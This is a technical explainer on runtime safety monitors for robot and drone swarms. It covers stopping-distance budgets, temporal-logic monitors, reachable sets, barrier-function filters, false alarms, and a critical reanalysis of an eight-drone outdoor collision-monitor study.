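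Suppose that two drones, A and B, fly towards each other at 10 m/s each. Both carry a predictive monitor, and their fallback action is to brake and hold position. The alarm on drone A could take this long to have an effect:

| Step | Longest delay |
|---|---|
| B measures its position and prepares a message | 0.1 s |
| The message reaches A | 0.4 s |
| A's monitor, which runs five times a second, reads the message | 0.2 s |
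| The monitor waits for a second reading to confirm the danger | 0.2 s |
| A's autopilot receives the brake command and the drone starts to slow | 0.1 s |
| Total | 1.0 s |

By the head-on formula used earlier, the distance they need when both brake at 5 m/s² is

$$2\left(10 \times 1 + \frac{10^2}{2 \times 5}\right) = 40 \text{ m}$$

plus the required separation. With a required separation of 5 m, the monitor has to raise the alarm when the measured separation is still 45 m. The drones close at 20 m/s, so every extra 0.1 s of delay adds 2 m. The confirming reading costs 4 m, and so does a single lost message if B sends five a second.

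This budget assumes that both drones brake. If only A's alarm works, B continues at 10 m/s and the two collide about 2.5 s after the measurement, before A has stopped. Braking is therefore a poor fallback when a neighbour may not respond. A would have to move out of the way, which takes more planning than stopping.

Developers also need a rule for ending the alarm. If both drones start moving again as soon as they are more than 45 m apart, they can keep triggering the same alarm until a battery runs low. To avoid this, the rule can let only one drone move at first, or require a new route before either moves.

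### Generating a monitor from a temporal-logic property

Programmers can write a monitor by hand or generate one from a property written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. Linear temporal logic (LTL) has operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". The separation requirement becomes "always safe", where "safe" is true whenever the pair's separation is above $D$.

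An LTL property describes a whole run, which in theory goes on forever, while a monitor has seen only the beginning. To deal with this, Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2007), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, use three verdicts. Let $u$ be what the monitor has observed so far, $w$ any infinite continuation, and $\varphi$ the property. In the notation of Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, the verdict is

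$$[u \models_3 \varphi] = \begin{cases} \text{satisfied} & \text{if } uw \models \varphi \text{ for every } w \\ \text{violated} & \text{if } uw \not\models \varphi \text{ for every } w \\ \text{undecided} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $uw \models \varphi$ means that the complete run has the property. The first two verdicts are final, because nothing that happens later can change them.

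A monitor can never report "always safe" as satisfied. Even after 10,000 hours without a violation, the verdict is still "undecided", because the robots could collide in the next second. The monitor can confirm "eventually the carrier is delivered" but never refute it, however late the carrier is. With only two verdicts, a monitor would have to call an unfinished run a success or a failure, and either could be wrong. Some properties can never be confirmed or refuted, such as the requirement in *Decentralized Runtime Verification for LTL Properties Using Global Clock* (2019) that a drone arrive at its destination and leave it infinitely often. Adding a deadline usually allows a final verdict, since "delivered within ten minutes" is settled after ten minutes at the latest.

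The property "safe until docked" can produce all three verdicts. The robot must keep its separation until it reaches its dock, and it must get there eventually. The generated monitor is a small machine with three states:

| Present state | Robot has docked | Not docked, separation above $D$ | Not docked, separation at or below $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | Go to satisfied | Stay | Go to violated |
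| Satisfied | Stay | Stay | Stay |
| Violated | Stay | Stay | Stay |

To build a monitor automatically, a program first constructs one automaton that accepts the runs with the property and another that accepts the runs without it. It then checks whether an accepted run can still continue from each state. *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (2025) describes the result as a finite machine that reads observations and outputs one of three verdicts. The verdict is "violated" once the first automaton has no accepted continuation left, "satisfied" once the second has none, and "inconclusive" until then. A swarm of 20 robots needs 190 copies of a monitor that checks one pair, although most copies do little at any moment.

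Generating a monitor automatically prevents programming errors in the monitor, but not errors in the property it checks. Schirmer used a verification tool to check existing specifications for aircraft monitors and found critical bugs that nobody had noticed. The property for a swarm monitor could also use the wrong $D$ or treat a missing position as zero.

The three verdicts also give no warning. Two drones 500 m apart and two drones 46 m apart on a collision course are both "undecided". *Predictive Varanus* (2026) describes monitors that consider only the continuations that a model of the system allows, so they can reach a final verdict sooner. Suppose the two drones above are moving along a single line and are 15 m apart, still closing at full speed. They need 20 m to brake even with no delay, so every continuation the model allows ends in a collision, and the monitor can report a violation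 before it happens. This is too late for a fallback action. A useful alarm has to come while the verdict is still undecided and the drones can still avoid a collision.

### Predicting a collision with reachable sets

Reachable sets provide that kind of warning. On a single line, a drone's reachable set of positions is an interval. Suppose that its measured position is $p$ with an error of up to $e$, its measured velocity is $v$ with an error of up to $e_v$, and it speeds up or slows down at no more than $a$. After a time $t$ it must be between

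$$p - e + (v - e_v)t - \tfrac{1}{2}at^2 \quad \text{and} \quad p + e + (v + e_v)t + \tfrac{1}{2}at^2$$

Suppose drone A is at 0 m and drone B is at 40 m, flying towards each other at 6 m/s. The position error is 1 m, the velocity error is 0.5 m/s, and the acceleration limit is 2 m/s².

| Time | Where A can be | Where B can be | Smallest possible separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | −1 to 1 m | 39 to 41 m | 38 m |
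| 1 s | 3.5 to 8.5 m | 31.5 to 36.5 m | 23 m |
| 2 s | 6 to 18 m | 22 to 34 m | 4 m |

The smallest possible separation after $t$ seconds is $38 - 13t - 2t^2$ metres, which falls to 5 m after 1.95 s. A monitor that assumed exact measurements and constant speed would calculate 2.9 s instead.

If the intervals stay more than 5 m apart for the whole prediction period, the drones will too, provided the model and the error limits are correct. A gust that accelerates a drone at more than 2 m/s² breaks that condition, and so does emergency braking at 5 m/s². When the intervals come too close, a violation is possible but may be very unlikely, because it could require both drones to have the worst errors and accelerate towards each other.

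Formation flight shows how cautious this method is. Suppose A follows 20 m behind B, both at 6 m/s. B might brake while A speeds up, so the smallest possible separation is now $18 - t - 2t^2$, which reaches 5 m after 2.3 s. A monitor that looks four seconds ahead would therefore raise an alarm for the entire flight. Developers can make it look less far ahead, as long as the warning time still covers the delay and the braking. They can also have drones broadcast their planned movement for the next few seconds, which makes the sets much smaller but assumes that each drone follows its plan.

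The monitor also needs to compare positions at the same moment. Two drones can safely cross the same point five seconds apart, but a monitor that compares all the places each could reach in the next ten seconds would report a conflict.

### Central monitors, onboard monitors and missing messages

A central monitor receives data from every robot, so it can check every pair of robots and rules about the whole swarm, such as a limit on how many drones may enter a zone. But it relies on radio to receive each report and send each command to brake. An onboard monitor can use the robot's own sensors and act when the radio fails, although it can check only neighbours that it detects or receives data from.

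Kempa, Cramer and Frank (2022), in *Swarm Mentality*, proposed a way for NASA spacecraft to combine the two. An engineer writes one property for the whole swarm, and a program turns it into a monitor for each member. In their example, four spacecraft observe GPS satellites, and at least one spacecraft must be monitoring every visible satellite. The program marks which values in the property each spacecraft can measure itself and which it must receive from the others. The language for writing properties can also express rules such as "battery charge above 80% for at least 75% of the swarm". It would also let members outvote a neighbour's report, which could help when a drone has a false satellite position.

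When a value does not arrive, the NASA monitors use the last known one by default. Kempa and colleagues list this poor handling of missing information as a weakness and suggest giving messages an expiry time. In their example, the spacecraft move relative to one another, so old data soon makes the monitor report violations, which errs on the side of caution. A collision monitor using old data can easily miss a real danger. If B was 100 m away when its radio failed, the monitor will keep reporting 100 m while B flies into A.

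When a monitor is missing data it needs, it should change its verdict to "unknown". This differs from "undecided" in temporal logic, where the monitor has observed everything so far but the verdict depends on what happens next. With "unknown", the monitor has missed part of the past, so watching for longer will not help unless the missing data turns up. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) adds further verdicts for properties that depend on something the monitor cannot observe.

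Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric*, tested how lost messages affect a simulated surveillance swarm. In one scenario, too many drones entered a restricted zone at once, although each was allowed to enter alone. If one drone's entry report is lost, a central monitor that only counts reports finds the number within the limit.

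Kekatos and colleagues compared this kind of simple central monitor with one that also tracks missing evidence. The second monitor keeps a reported violation if the messages supporting it arrived, because further messages could not undo it. It changes "no violation" to "unknown" whenever evidence is missing. They ran each of four scenarios without faults, with a lost report and with a silent drone. These runs contained 18 violations. The simple monitor reported "no violation" for nine of them, all in runs with a fault, while the second monitor did so for none.

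That result follows almost directly from the design, since Kekatos and colleagues removed messages that the monitor needed to recognise the violation. They describe the tests as controlled experiments, not as a measure of accuracy in real operation. The second monitor did not find the nine violations either. It returned "unknown" for them, as it did when harmless missions lost messages, so an operator who receives that verdict knows only that the monitor could not confirm that the swarm was safe.

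The method must detect missing messages. If messages are numbered, the monitor can detect a gap, but only when a later message arrives. To detect that a drone has gone completely silent, the monitor needs its own clock. When Kekatos and colleagues turned off the gap check, the monitor again missed a violation because a report was lost. With the clock turned off, it missed two violations because a drone had gone silent.

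If the monitor tolerates longer silences, it makes fewer false reports but takes longer to detect a jammed drone. In 300 simulated missions with irregular radio delays, a limit of 2 s caused about 2.9 false reports of silence per mission. With a limit of 5 s, there were about 0.5 per mission, and the monitor detected a jammed drone in roughly 4 s. With 10 s, there were no false reports, but detection took about 9 s. Kekatos and colleagues prefer 5 s, which is sensible for checking mission rules but far too long for drones closing at 20 m/s, since the gap between them shrinks by 80 m in 4 s.

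A collision monitor can set the limit by distance. The drones in the stopping-distance budget need 45 m, so if B was last reported at a distance $d$, A can accept a silence of

$$\frac{d - 45}{20} \text{ seconds}$$

beyond the normal message delay. That gives 2.75 s at 100 m but only 0.25 s at 50 m, little more than one missed message.

A monitor that keeps reported violations must also compare positions from the same moment, or allow for movement between the two readings. If it compares robot A's new position with robot B's old one, it can report a violation that never happened, because B has since moved away.

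### Barrier functions in the Robotarium

The default safety filter in *The Robotarium* uses barrier functions. A barrier function $h$ is positive when the robots are safe and zero at the limit. For two robots whose centres are a distance $d$ apart and must stay at least $D_s$ apart, it is

$$h = d^2 - D_s^2$$

The filter allows only velocities that satisfy

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\gamma h$$

where $\gamma$ is a positive constant. The robots may approach each other, but more and more slowly as $h$ gets smaller. Because $dh/dt$ is $2d$ times the rate at which the distance changes, the condition limits the closing speed $c$ to

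$$c \le \frac{\gamma\,(d^2 - D_s^2)}{2d}$$

For $d$ = 0.3 m, $D_s$ = 0.2 m and $\gamma$ = 1 per second, $h$ is 0.05 m² and the closing speed may not exceed 0.05/0.6 = 0.083 m/s. The limit falls to zero as the robots get closer:

| Distance between centres | Highest closing speed |
|---|---|
| 0.50 m | 0.210 m/s |
| 0.30 m | 0.083 m/s |
| 0.25 m | 0.045 m/s |
| 0.21 m | 0.010 m/s |
| 0.20 m | 0 |

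If the condition holds at every moment, then $h(t) \ge h(0)e^{-\gamma t}$. When the robots start in a safe state, with $h(0) > 0$, the right-hand side never reaches zero, so they remain safe.

The value of $\gamma$ determines how early the filter acts. Two Robotarium robots driving straight toward each other at top speed approach at 0.2 m/s. With $D_s$ = 0.2 m and $\gamma$ = 1 per second, the filter starts to slow them when they are 48 cm apart, which is more than half the width of the 130 by 90 cm table. Raising $\gamma$ to 10 per second reduces that distance to 22 cm.

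Many velocities may satisfy the condition, and the filter picks the ones closest to what the user's program asked for. If $\hat{u}_i$ is the requested velocity of robot $i$ and $u_i$ the one it receives, the filter minimises

$$\sum_i \lVert u_i - \hat{u}_i \rVert^2$$

subject to the condition for every pair, similar conditions for the edges of the table, and each robot's top speed. When no condition is at risk, the requested commands go through unchanged.

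If two robots 0.3 m apart are each commanded to drive towards the other at 0.1 m/s, the filter slows both to 0.042 m/s. If only one is commanded to move and the other to stay still, the smallest total change slows the first to 0.092 m/s and makes the second back away at 0.008 m/s. The filter can therefore move a robot whose own program commanded it to stop, and the calculation is wrong if that robot has a broken motor.

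The number of pairs also affects the computing time. One computer took 5.6 ms to calculate all the velocities for 10 robots and 78 ms for 100. The tracking camera delivers an image every 33 ms, so the larger calculation would fall behind. Dividing the work so that each robot considers only its neighbours reduced the time to 5.4 ms per robot for a swarm of 100. However, this was measured on a desktop computer with a 3.6 GHz processor, and the robots' 160 MHz chips would need considerably longer.

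### When the robots do not obey the command exactly

The proof in *The Robotarium* assumes that a robot reaches its commanded velocity instantly. The paper cites earlier theory to show that the guarantee is robust to some disturbances, but it does not calculate how much wheel slip or delay the Robotarium's own robots can tolerate.

Suppose wheel slip makes two robots close 2 cm/s faster than commanded while their programs keep pushing them together. Once they are closer than $D_s$, $h$ is negative and the filter commands them to separate. They settle at the distance where the commanded separation speed equals the extra closing speed from slip. For $D_s$ = 0.2 m, a simple estimate puts this distance at 18.1 cm with $\gamma$ = 1 per second, almost 2 cm too close, and at 19.8 cm with $\gamma$ = 10 per second.

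The condition in a robust barrier function includes the largest expected error. In this example, the filter would lower the permitted closing speed at 0.3 m by 0.02 m/s, from 0.083 to 0.063 m/s. The robots then stop slightly farther apart than $D_s$ when there is no slip. The guarantee holds as long as the real error stays below the assumed one, so someone has to measure the real error on the actual floor.

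Developers can allow for delay in $D_s$ as they do in $D$, by adding the distance the robots close during the delay. If positions are 0.1 s old and the closing speed is 0.2 m/s, they add 2 cm.

Limited acceleration is a more serious problem for fast drones. The pair from the stopping-distance budget, with $D_s$ = 5 m, need 20 m to brake, so they must start braking when they are at least 25 m apart. With $\gamma$ = 2 per second, the filter leaves them at full speed until they are 21 m apart, which is too late. With $\gamma$ = 1 per second, it acts at 41 m, which would be early enough without any delay, but the one-second delay raises the required distance to 45 m. A large $\gamma$ handles steady slip better but demands harder braking, and the model must include acceleration whatever the value of $\gamma$.

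### False alarms and the Superialist monitor

Developers have to count both missed dangers and false alarms, because a monitor that raises an alarm all the time never misses a collision. Few studies do this in detail. In *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety*, Khatiri, Mohammadi Amin and colleagues (2025) counted both for Superialist, a program that was designed to monitor single drones as they avoid stationary obstacles, not swarms.

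Superialist reads only the heading commands from the drone's obstacle avoidance software. The test drone has one forward-facing camera, so it turns back and forth when it cannot find a way through. A neural network learns to compress and reconstruct five-second pieces of normal heading data. Erratic headings increase the reconstruction error, and Superialist raises an alarm if the average error over four overlapping pieces exceeds a threshold.

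Three of the researchers watched the simulated flights and labelled each one as certain or uncertain, and as safe or unsafe. A flight was unsafe if the drone came within 1 m of an obstacle, or within 3 m on a path that looked likely to end in a collision.

| | First test set | Second test set |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain flights that Superialist detected | 27 of 32 | 155 of 166 |
| Alarms that were correct about uncertainty | 27 of 30 | 155 of 162 |
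| Unsafe flights with an alarm | 13 of 25 | 120 of 138 |
| Alarms on flights that were unsafe | 13 of 30 | 120 of 162 |

Superialist detects hesitation well, but hesitation is only loosely related to danger. In the first set, half of the uncertain flights were safe because the drone found a good route. In nine of the 25 unsafe flights, the drone followed a bad path without hesitating, so even a perfect detector of hesitation would have missed them.

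About 10% of the safe flights in each set had a false alarm. The researchers had generated the flights to be difficult, and 13% to 25% of them were unsafe. If only one flight in 1,000 were unsafe in ordinary service and the rates from the second set still applied, there would be more than 100 false alarms for every correct one. The real ratio would probably be better, since drones hesitate less when there are few obstacles. Still, a pilot supervising 20 drones could not respond carefully to every alarm at anything like that rate.

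The first warning came 42 to 50 s, on average, before the drone was within 1 m of an obstacle, which gives a pilot plenty of time to take over. This lead time depends on the drone hovering in front of the obstacle while it looks for a way past, which two drones flying at each other would not do. Each alarm is based on four pieces of data spanning 12.5 s, and in that time two drones flying towards each other at 10 m/s each would close 250 m. The flights also had no wind and no moving obstacles. MazraehKhatiri suggests sending the warnings to both the flight controller and the operator, and using the logged incidents to generate new simulation tests. That would also be useful for a swarm, whatever monitor produced the warnings.

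Developers can reduce false alarms by having the monitor report a danger only if it persists. Kempa and colleagues allow five time steps for a condition to recover before the monitor reports a violation, which filters out short gaps in coverage and reduces alarm fatigue. Satellites have time to wait, but in the stopping-distance budget, waiting for one more reading adds 4 m to the distance at which the alarm must start, so more encounters count as dangerous. Better measurements and shorter delays reduce false alarms without increasing this distance.

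### Deadlock and fallback actions that create new danger

Like the separation property, the barrier condition always holds for robots that start safe and stand still. The Robotarium's filter can therefore always find a safe command, but it also allows deadlock. Two robots that meet head-on, each with its target behind the other, slow down and stop just over $D_s$ apart, because the smallest safe change to their commands reduces their speed without turning them. Small errors in position can break the symmetry, and *The Robotarium* shows ten robots swapping places with the filter on. Developers who cannot rely on such errors can add a sideways push or give one robot priority. They should also include the progress requirement in the monitor, so that a stationary pair raises an alarm.

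A fallback action can also endanger a robot that was not involved in the alarm. Suppose a third drone, C, follows 12 m behind A at the same 10 m/s, and A brakes to avoid B. If C brakes just as hard but starts one second later, the gap shrinks by 10 m, to 2 m. C needs to be at least 15 m behind A to keep a separation of 5 m. Climbing or descending instead can endanger other drones above or below.

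One solution is to predict the fallback action as well as normal flight. Before A reaches a position where it might have to brake, its monitor calculates the reachable set of the braking manoeuvre and checks it against every neighbour, including C. If braking would bring A too close to C, A has to slow down earlier or keep another escape route open. In a dense swarm, this check may fail so often that the drones can barely move, which suggests they are flying too close together for their delays and braking ability.

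The fallback can fail outright as well. If a conflict would end in a collision without intervention, the monitor catches a share $q$ of such conflicts, and the fallback works in a share $r$ of the alarms, the chance of a collision is

$$1 - qr$$

With $q$ = 99% and $r$ = 95%, about 6% of these conflicts still end in a collision. Improving the monitor to $q$ = 100% would only reduce this to 5%.

If a monitor uses the same position estimates as the controller, it can miss a conflict caused by an error in those estimates. Tests that rely on the robots' own position estimates have the same weakness. A second source, such as a radio measurement of the distance between the drones, makes it less likely that one error affects both the monitor and the controller.

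### What a run without alarms establishes

If a recording monitor receives every position accurately and on time, and reports no violation in an eight-hour shift, then the robots kept their separation during that shift, apart from any brief dip between samples. This is stronger than a prediction from simulation because it concerns the real robots in the real room, but it covers only the states they passed through. Caldas and colleagues describe this limited coverage as a trade-off of runtime verification. If no two robots met head-on with a failed radio, the log contains no evidence about that encounter, and a busier shift the next day could produce one. The monitor should record "unknown" for any period with missing messages, and the developers cannot count that period as free of violations.

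A predictive monitor that raised no alarms provides little evidence about the fallback action, because the robots never used it. Developers can test the fallback by deliberately triggering alarms in physical trials. If it works in all of 40 independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure probability is still about 7%. The trials also need other drones behind, above and below the braking drone, since a fallback that works for two drones alone may fail in a dense swarm.

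## Eight outdoor drones tested with all three methods

Phillips and colleagues tested one swarm of eight outdoor drones using simulation, physical trials and a runtime monitor. They published most of their settings and timings, so readers can check their calculations, several of which need correcting.

The drones were identical quadcopters. A flight controller steered each one, and a Raspberry Pi 4, a small low-cost computer, ran its collision monitor. XBee radios carried messages between drones on a first-come, first-served basis. After early attempts, the team concluded that these radios were too unreliable for a central monitor, so each drone checked its own safety.

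### A box of possible positions

Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2019), in *Real-Time Verification for Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems*, designed the original algorithm and tested it on eight simulated quadcopters. In the version that Phillips and colleagues flew, each drone goes through these steps every 0.5 s:

1. It takes its estimated position and velocity and allows for errors of up to 1.5 m and 1.5 m/s.
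2. It calculates a box that should contain every position it could reach in the next 4 s.
3. It broadcasts the box, with the time at which the box expires.
4. It compares its own box with each one that arrives, unless the arriving box has already expired.
5. If two boxes overlap, it brakes and hovers until the ground station sends an all-clear.

The calculation in step 2 is called face-lifting. The program works out how far each face of the box could move during a time step and pushes it outwards by that much. Its first attempt covers all 4 s in a single step, which is quick but can make the box much too large. While time remains, it halves the step and starts again, and it keeps the last box it finishes. The team set a time limit of 5 ms for the whole calculation.

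The published motion model assumes that a drone keeps its present velocity. For a drone at its top speed of 10 m/s, the box therefore extends

$$1.5 + (10 + 1.5) \times 4 = 47.5 \text{ m}$$

ahead of the drone, 1.5 m behind it and 7.5 m to each side. A hovering drone has a box that extends 7.5 m in every direction.

Two drones flying head-on at top speed have overlapping boxes once they are 95 m apart, which is 4.75 s before they would collide. That is plenty of warning, but the same boxes make close formations impossible without setting off alarms. At top speed, a drone directly behind another would have to stay 49 m back, and two hovering drones at the same height would need to be 15 m apart. Phillips and colleagues argue that standard aviation systems would raise constant false alarms in a tight formation, but by this arithmetic their own monitor would too. This did not happen in their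 flights because the drones kept a loose formation and moved slowly.

The size of a drone's box also depends on its compass direction. A drone flying due east at top speed has a box 49 m long and 15 m wide, covering 735 m². If it flies north-east instead, the sides of the box still run north–south and east–west, so the box becomes a 37 m square covering almost twice the area. Two drones flying north-east can therefore set off an alarm when the same pair flying east would not.

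The monitor compares whole boxes without regard to time, so it raises the false alarms described earlier when drones cross the same point seconds apart. But ignoring time also makes the fallback action safer. A drone that brakes in a straight line stays inside the box it has already broadcast, so if that box does not overlap a neighbour's, the drone can stop without getting in the neighbour's way, as long as both boxes are correct.

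### Choosing the settings in simulation

The team built a simulator in which each drone ran ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot. Each simulated drone was connected to a container, a package that holds a program and everything it needs to run. The team later installed the same container on the real drones, so this was software-in-the-loop simulation of both the autopilot and the monitor. The team had rewritten the monitor in C++ because an early Python version was too slow.

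In simulated missions, a 4 s horizon with a check every 0.5 s gave drones at top speed enough time to detect a collision and brake. The team chose the 5 ms limit by running the box calculation for the most demanding cases, with the highest speed and acceleration. After about 4 ms, further rounds changed the box by less than the 1.5 m position error, so they weren't worth the time.

The simulation delivered every message without realistic delay, so it could not show whether a 4 s horizon was enough over a real radio network. If the drones brake at 5 m/s², as in the earlier stopping-distance example, one flying at 10 m/s needs 10 m to stop and therefore 1 s of warning. Waiting for the next check can add another 0.5 s. A horizon of about 2 s would probably have been enough in simulation, but the real drones needed much of the remaining time to allow for late and missing messages.

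### The forced rendezvous

The real drones first flew a simple mission, tracking a ground target over an area of 7,800 m². They all flew at the same height, and the plan should not have set off any alarms. Then the ground station ordered every drone to the same latitude, longitude and height, to imitate a faulty command from the swarm's controller. As the drones sped up, their boxes grew until they overlapped, and the drones braked. They resumed tracking after the all-clear.

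The fallback, like the monitor, depends on satellite navigation. According to ArduPilot's *Brake Mode*, the mode stops the vehicle as quickly as its acceleration and tilt limits allow, but it requires GPS and works well only with a good position estimate. A drone that loses its position can therefore lose both the monitor's warning and the ability to brake, a fault the team did not test in flight.

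The drones detected all 140 attempts to force a collision, on average 3.2 s before the collision would have happened. At top speed a drone covers 32 m in that time, so a gentle deceleration of 1.6 m/s² would be enough to stop it within that distance. But Phillips and colleagues don't report the shortest warning or the smallest separation between two drones, either of which would be a better measure of safety than the average warning. They also don't report the number of false alarms.

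The number 140 appears in three places with different meanings. The abstract gives 140 vehicle flights, including six swarm flights with eight drones each. Elsewhere the team describes 140 flights across six swarm deployments, and the results section reports 140 attempts to force a collision. Six flights of eight drones make only 48 vehicle flights, which leaves 92 for smaller groups or single drones, and any solo flights could not have been attempts to make drones collide with each other. Eight drones form 28 pairs, so six rendezvous would bring together 168 pairs rather than 140. Five would give exactly 140, though that may be a coincidence.

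The count matters because of what a perfect record can prove. By the zero-failure formula from the section on physical trials, the 95% upper bound on the chance of missing a forced collision depends on how many independent attempts there were:

| What counts as one independent attempt | Number | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Each reported attempt | 140 | 2.1% |
| Each swarm flight, plus the other 92 vehicle flights in pairs | 52 | 5.6% |
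| Each swarm flight only | 6 | 39% |

The middle row is a guess about how the other flights were organised. The last row is probably too harsh, since a swarm flight may have included several rendezvous and each drone has to detect the danger for itself. But the eight drones in a flight share the same software, weather, radio network and command, so 2.1% is too generous. The team could narrow the range by publishing the number of drones and rendezvous in each flight.

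### What the timing logs exposed

Each drone logged how long every step took. The longest times on any drone were:

| Step | First phase of flights | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating the box | 16 ms | 5.3 ms |
| Getting a message to another drone | 0.97 s | 2.77 s |
| Decoding a message | 0.13 ms | 0.07 ms |
| Checking two boxes for overlap | 0.012 ms | 0.71 ms |

In the first phase, each of the eight drones took 15 or 16 ms for its slowest calculation of a box, about three times the limit. The original algorithm caused the overrun because it starts another round of face-lifting if any time is left, then runs that round to the end. Each round halves the step, which doubles the number of steps, so it takes about twice as long as the round before.

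To correct this, the team timed the first ten rounds on a Raspberry Pi and fitted a curve to the total time for $n$ rounds:

$$t = 417\,e^{0.654n} \text{ microseconds}$$

This gives 3.0 ms for three rounds and 5.7 ms for four. The new version predicts the total before it starts a round, adds 5% for safety, and stops if the result is over the limit. In the second phase the longest times were between 4.7 and 5.3 ms, and six of the eight drones still went over 5 ms.

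The doubling does not seem to fully explain why the calculation took 15 ms in flight. On the fitted curve, a round that starts before 5 ms always finishes by 9.6 ms, so something else must have slowed the calculation, likely other programs running on the same computer. The new version's worst times are also well above the 3.0 ms that the curve predicts for three rounds. A team that relied on the curve alone would underestimate the time needed in the air.

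The overrun did no harm in these flights because 15 ms is only 3% of the 0.5 s between checks. With a limit of 300 ms, the same fault could have used the entire 0.5 s and left no time to compare boxes.

The radio was a much bigger problem than the processor. Messages took 0.3 to 0.6 s to arrive on average, compared with 1 to 3 ms in the tests by Tran and colleagues, who also assumed that every message would eventually arrive. In the outdoor flights, each drone received only about 60% of the messages it should have. In the first phase, the longest delays on two of the eight drones were clearly longer than on the rest, even though all eight had identical hardware and software. Tests on one pair of drones could easily have missed this problem.

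The longest delay then nearly tripled in the second phase. Phillips and colleagues do not explain this, but other measurements suggest that it may have no special cause. Vera-Amaro, Luviano-Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement-Informed Latency Limits for Real-Time UAV Swarm Coordination*, collected more than 15,000 delay measurements from drones in flight using a different kind of radio, LoRa. They found that delays came in bursts and were occasionally very long. If XBee delays behave similarly, the longest recorded delay will keep growing beyond 2.77 s as the drones fly more.

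### The 99% argument

With 40% of messages missing, the team had to work out how often the drones should broadcast. They reason that if each message has a 40% chance of being lost, the chance that at least one of five arrives is

$$1 - 0.4^5 \approx 99\%$$

The drones should therefore send five messages between the moment a collision first becomes predictable and the collision itself.

Suppose that drone A is hovering and drone B is flying towards it. A calculates a box that overlaps B's and broadcasts it. If the collision is due a time $T$ after that calculation (4 s here) and the message takes a time $\tau_b$ to arrive, B has $T - \tau_b$ left when it receives the first message. Four more follow at intervals of $T_v$, and the fifth arrives just in time if

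$$T_v = \frac{T - \tau_b}{4}$$

This follows from Phillips and colleagues' derivation, but their final formula has $T + \tau_b$ in the numerator. The plus sign must be an error, because it would let the drones broadcast less often as message delays grew.

Even the corrected formula leaves no time for braking, since the fifth message arrives at the moment of the collision. Reserving the 1 s worked out above for braking gives stricter limits:

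| Message delay | Formula as published | Corrected | Corrected, with 1 s for braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s, typical | 1.13 s | 0.88 s | 0.63 s |
| 0.97 s, worst in first phase | 1.24 s | 0.76 s | 0.51 s |
| 2.77 s, worst in second phase | 1.69 s | 0.31 s | 0.06 s |

The drones broadcast every 0.5 s, which is frequent enough for every delay in the first phase, even allowing time to brake, but not for the longest delays in the second. In that phase, seven of the eight drones had at least one message that took more than 2 s. If every message took 2.77 s, B would receive at most three before the collision, with a 94% chance of receiving at least one. Only the first would leave time to brake, so the chance of receiving a message in time to brake would be 60%. These figures are pessimistic because most messages arrive much faster.

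Broadcasting more often could increase both message losses and delays. Shortening the interval from 0.5 s to 0.31 s would add about 60% more messages to a network that already loses 40% of them.

The 99% also requires losses to be independent, which they are not when a radio cuts out for seconds at a time, as in the earlier fault-injection example. *CC-OPI* (2026), a simulation study of how drones divide up tasks, models this with links that switch between a good state and a bad state in which they lose everything. Each outage lasts 5 s on average. In a model of this kind, with 40% of messages lost overall and an average of $m$ messages lost in a row, the chance of losing five in succession is

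$$0.4\left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\right)^4$$

For drones that broadcast every 0.5 s:

| Average outage | Chance that all five messages are lost |
|---|---|
| 0.83 s (independent losses) | 1% |
| 1 s | 2.5% |
| 2 s | 13% |
| 5 s | 26% |

Phillips and colleagues do not report how long their outages lasted, although it should be possible to work this out from the drones' logs of received boxes. Wen and Dargie (2021) made the closest measurements, in *Evaluation of the Quality of Aerial Links in Low-Power Wireless Sensor Networks*, by sending messages between a drone and nine small radios on the ground. On the channels with heavy interference, more than 99% of the runs of lost messages were shorter than ten messages, which is about 0.6 s at most at 16 messages a second. An outage that short would usually affect only one or two of the swarm's messages, which suggests that the first two rows of the table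 are more realistic than the last two.

Distance is a more serious concern, because in the same experiments reception became erratic beyond 20 m and fell below 20% beyond 60 m. Two drones flying head-on at top speed are 80 m apart four seconds before they collide. Reception could also differ widely between pairs of drones without changing the 60% average. If half the pairs receive 90% of their messages and the other half 30%, the chance of losing all five messages is 8% instead of 1%. Reception should improve as the drones get closer, but they will then have less time to stop.

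It also matters which drone misses the message. If losses in the two directions are independent, there is a 48% chance in any period that only one drone of a pair receives the other's message. In the example above, A is already hovering and B has to brake, so it doesn't help if only A receives the other's box.

The perfect record in the rendezvous does not settle any of this, because detection is easier there than in an ordinary encounter between two drones, even though more drones converge. When all eight head for one point, a box from any of the other seven could make a drone brake. If losses are independent, the chance of missing all seven boxes in one period is under 0.2%. When only two drones are on a collision course, the chance of missing the one relevant box is 40%.

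### How many drones the monitor could handle

Each drone has to calculate its own box and then decode and check the boxes of all the others before the next period begins. Phillips and colleagues use this to estimate the largest possible swarm:

$$N \le \frac{T_v - \tau_{rs} - \tau_e}{\tau_d + \tau_c} + 1$$

Here $\tau_{rs}$ is the time to calculate a box, $\tau_e$ the time to encode it (less than 0.02 ms), $\tau_d$ the time to decode a message and $\tau_c$ the time to check for overlap. With the longest times from the first phase, the calculated limit is 3,968 drones.

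The published times do not produce that number. With the longest first-phase times, the formula gives

$$\frac{0.5 - 0.016}{0.00013 + 0.000012} + 1 \approx 3{,}400$$

Rounding in the published times could raise this to at most about 3,550. The second-phase times give only about 630, because checking for overlap took up to 0.71 ms instead of 0.012 ms. The team does not explain why the check became slower. Since the second phase used the improved program, 630 is the better estimate.

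These figures all leave out the time needed to send messages by radio. Tran and colleagues included the time to transfer each message, which was a few milliseconds, in their own estimate and arrived at 64 to 168 drones. The outdoor swarm's messages took more than a hundred times as long, but its estimate could still reach the thousands because it left out transfers. Phillips and colleagues acknowledge that their number covers only computing and that the network would fail well before the processor. They suggest giving each drone its own time slot for sending. Drones can also adjust how often they send. *Co-Regulated Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Uncrewed Aircraft System Swarms* describes seven outdoor drones that do this, and one result was better service from an onboard collision avoidance program.

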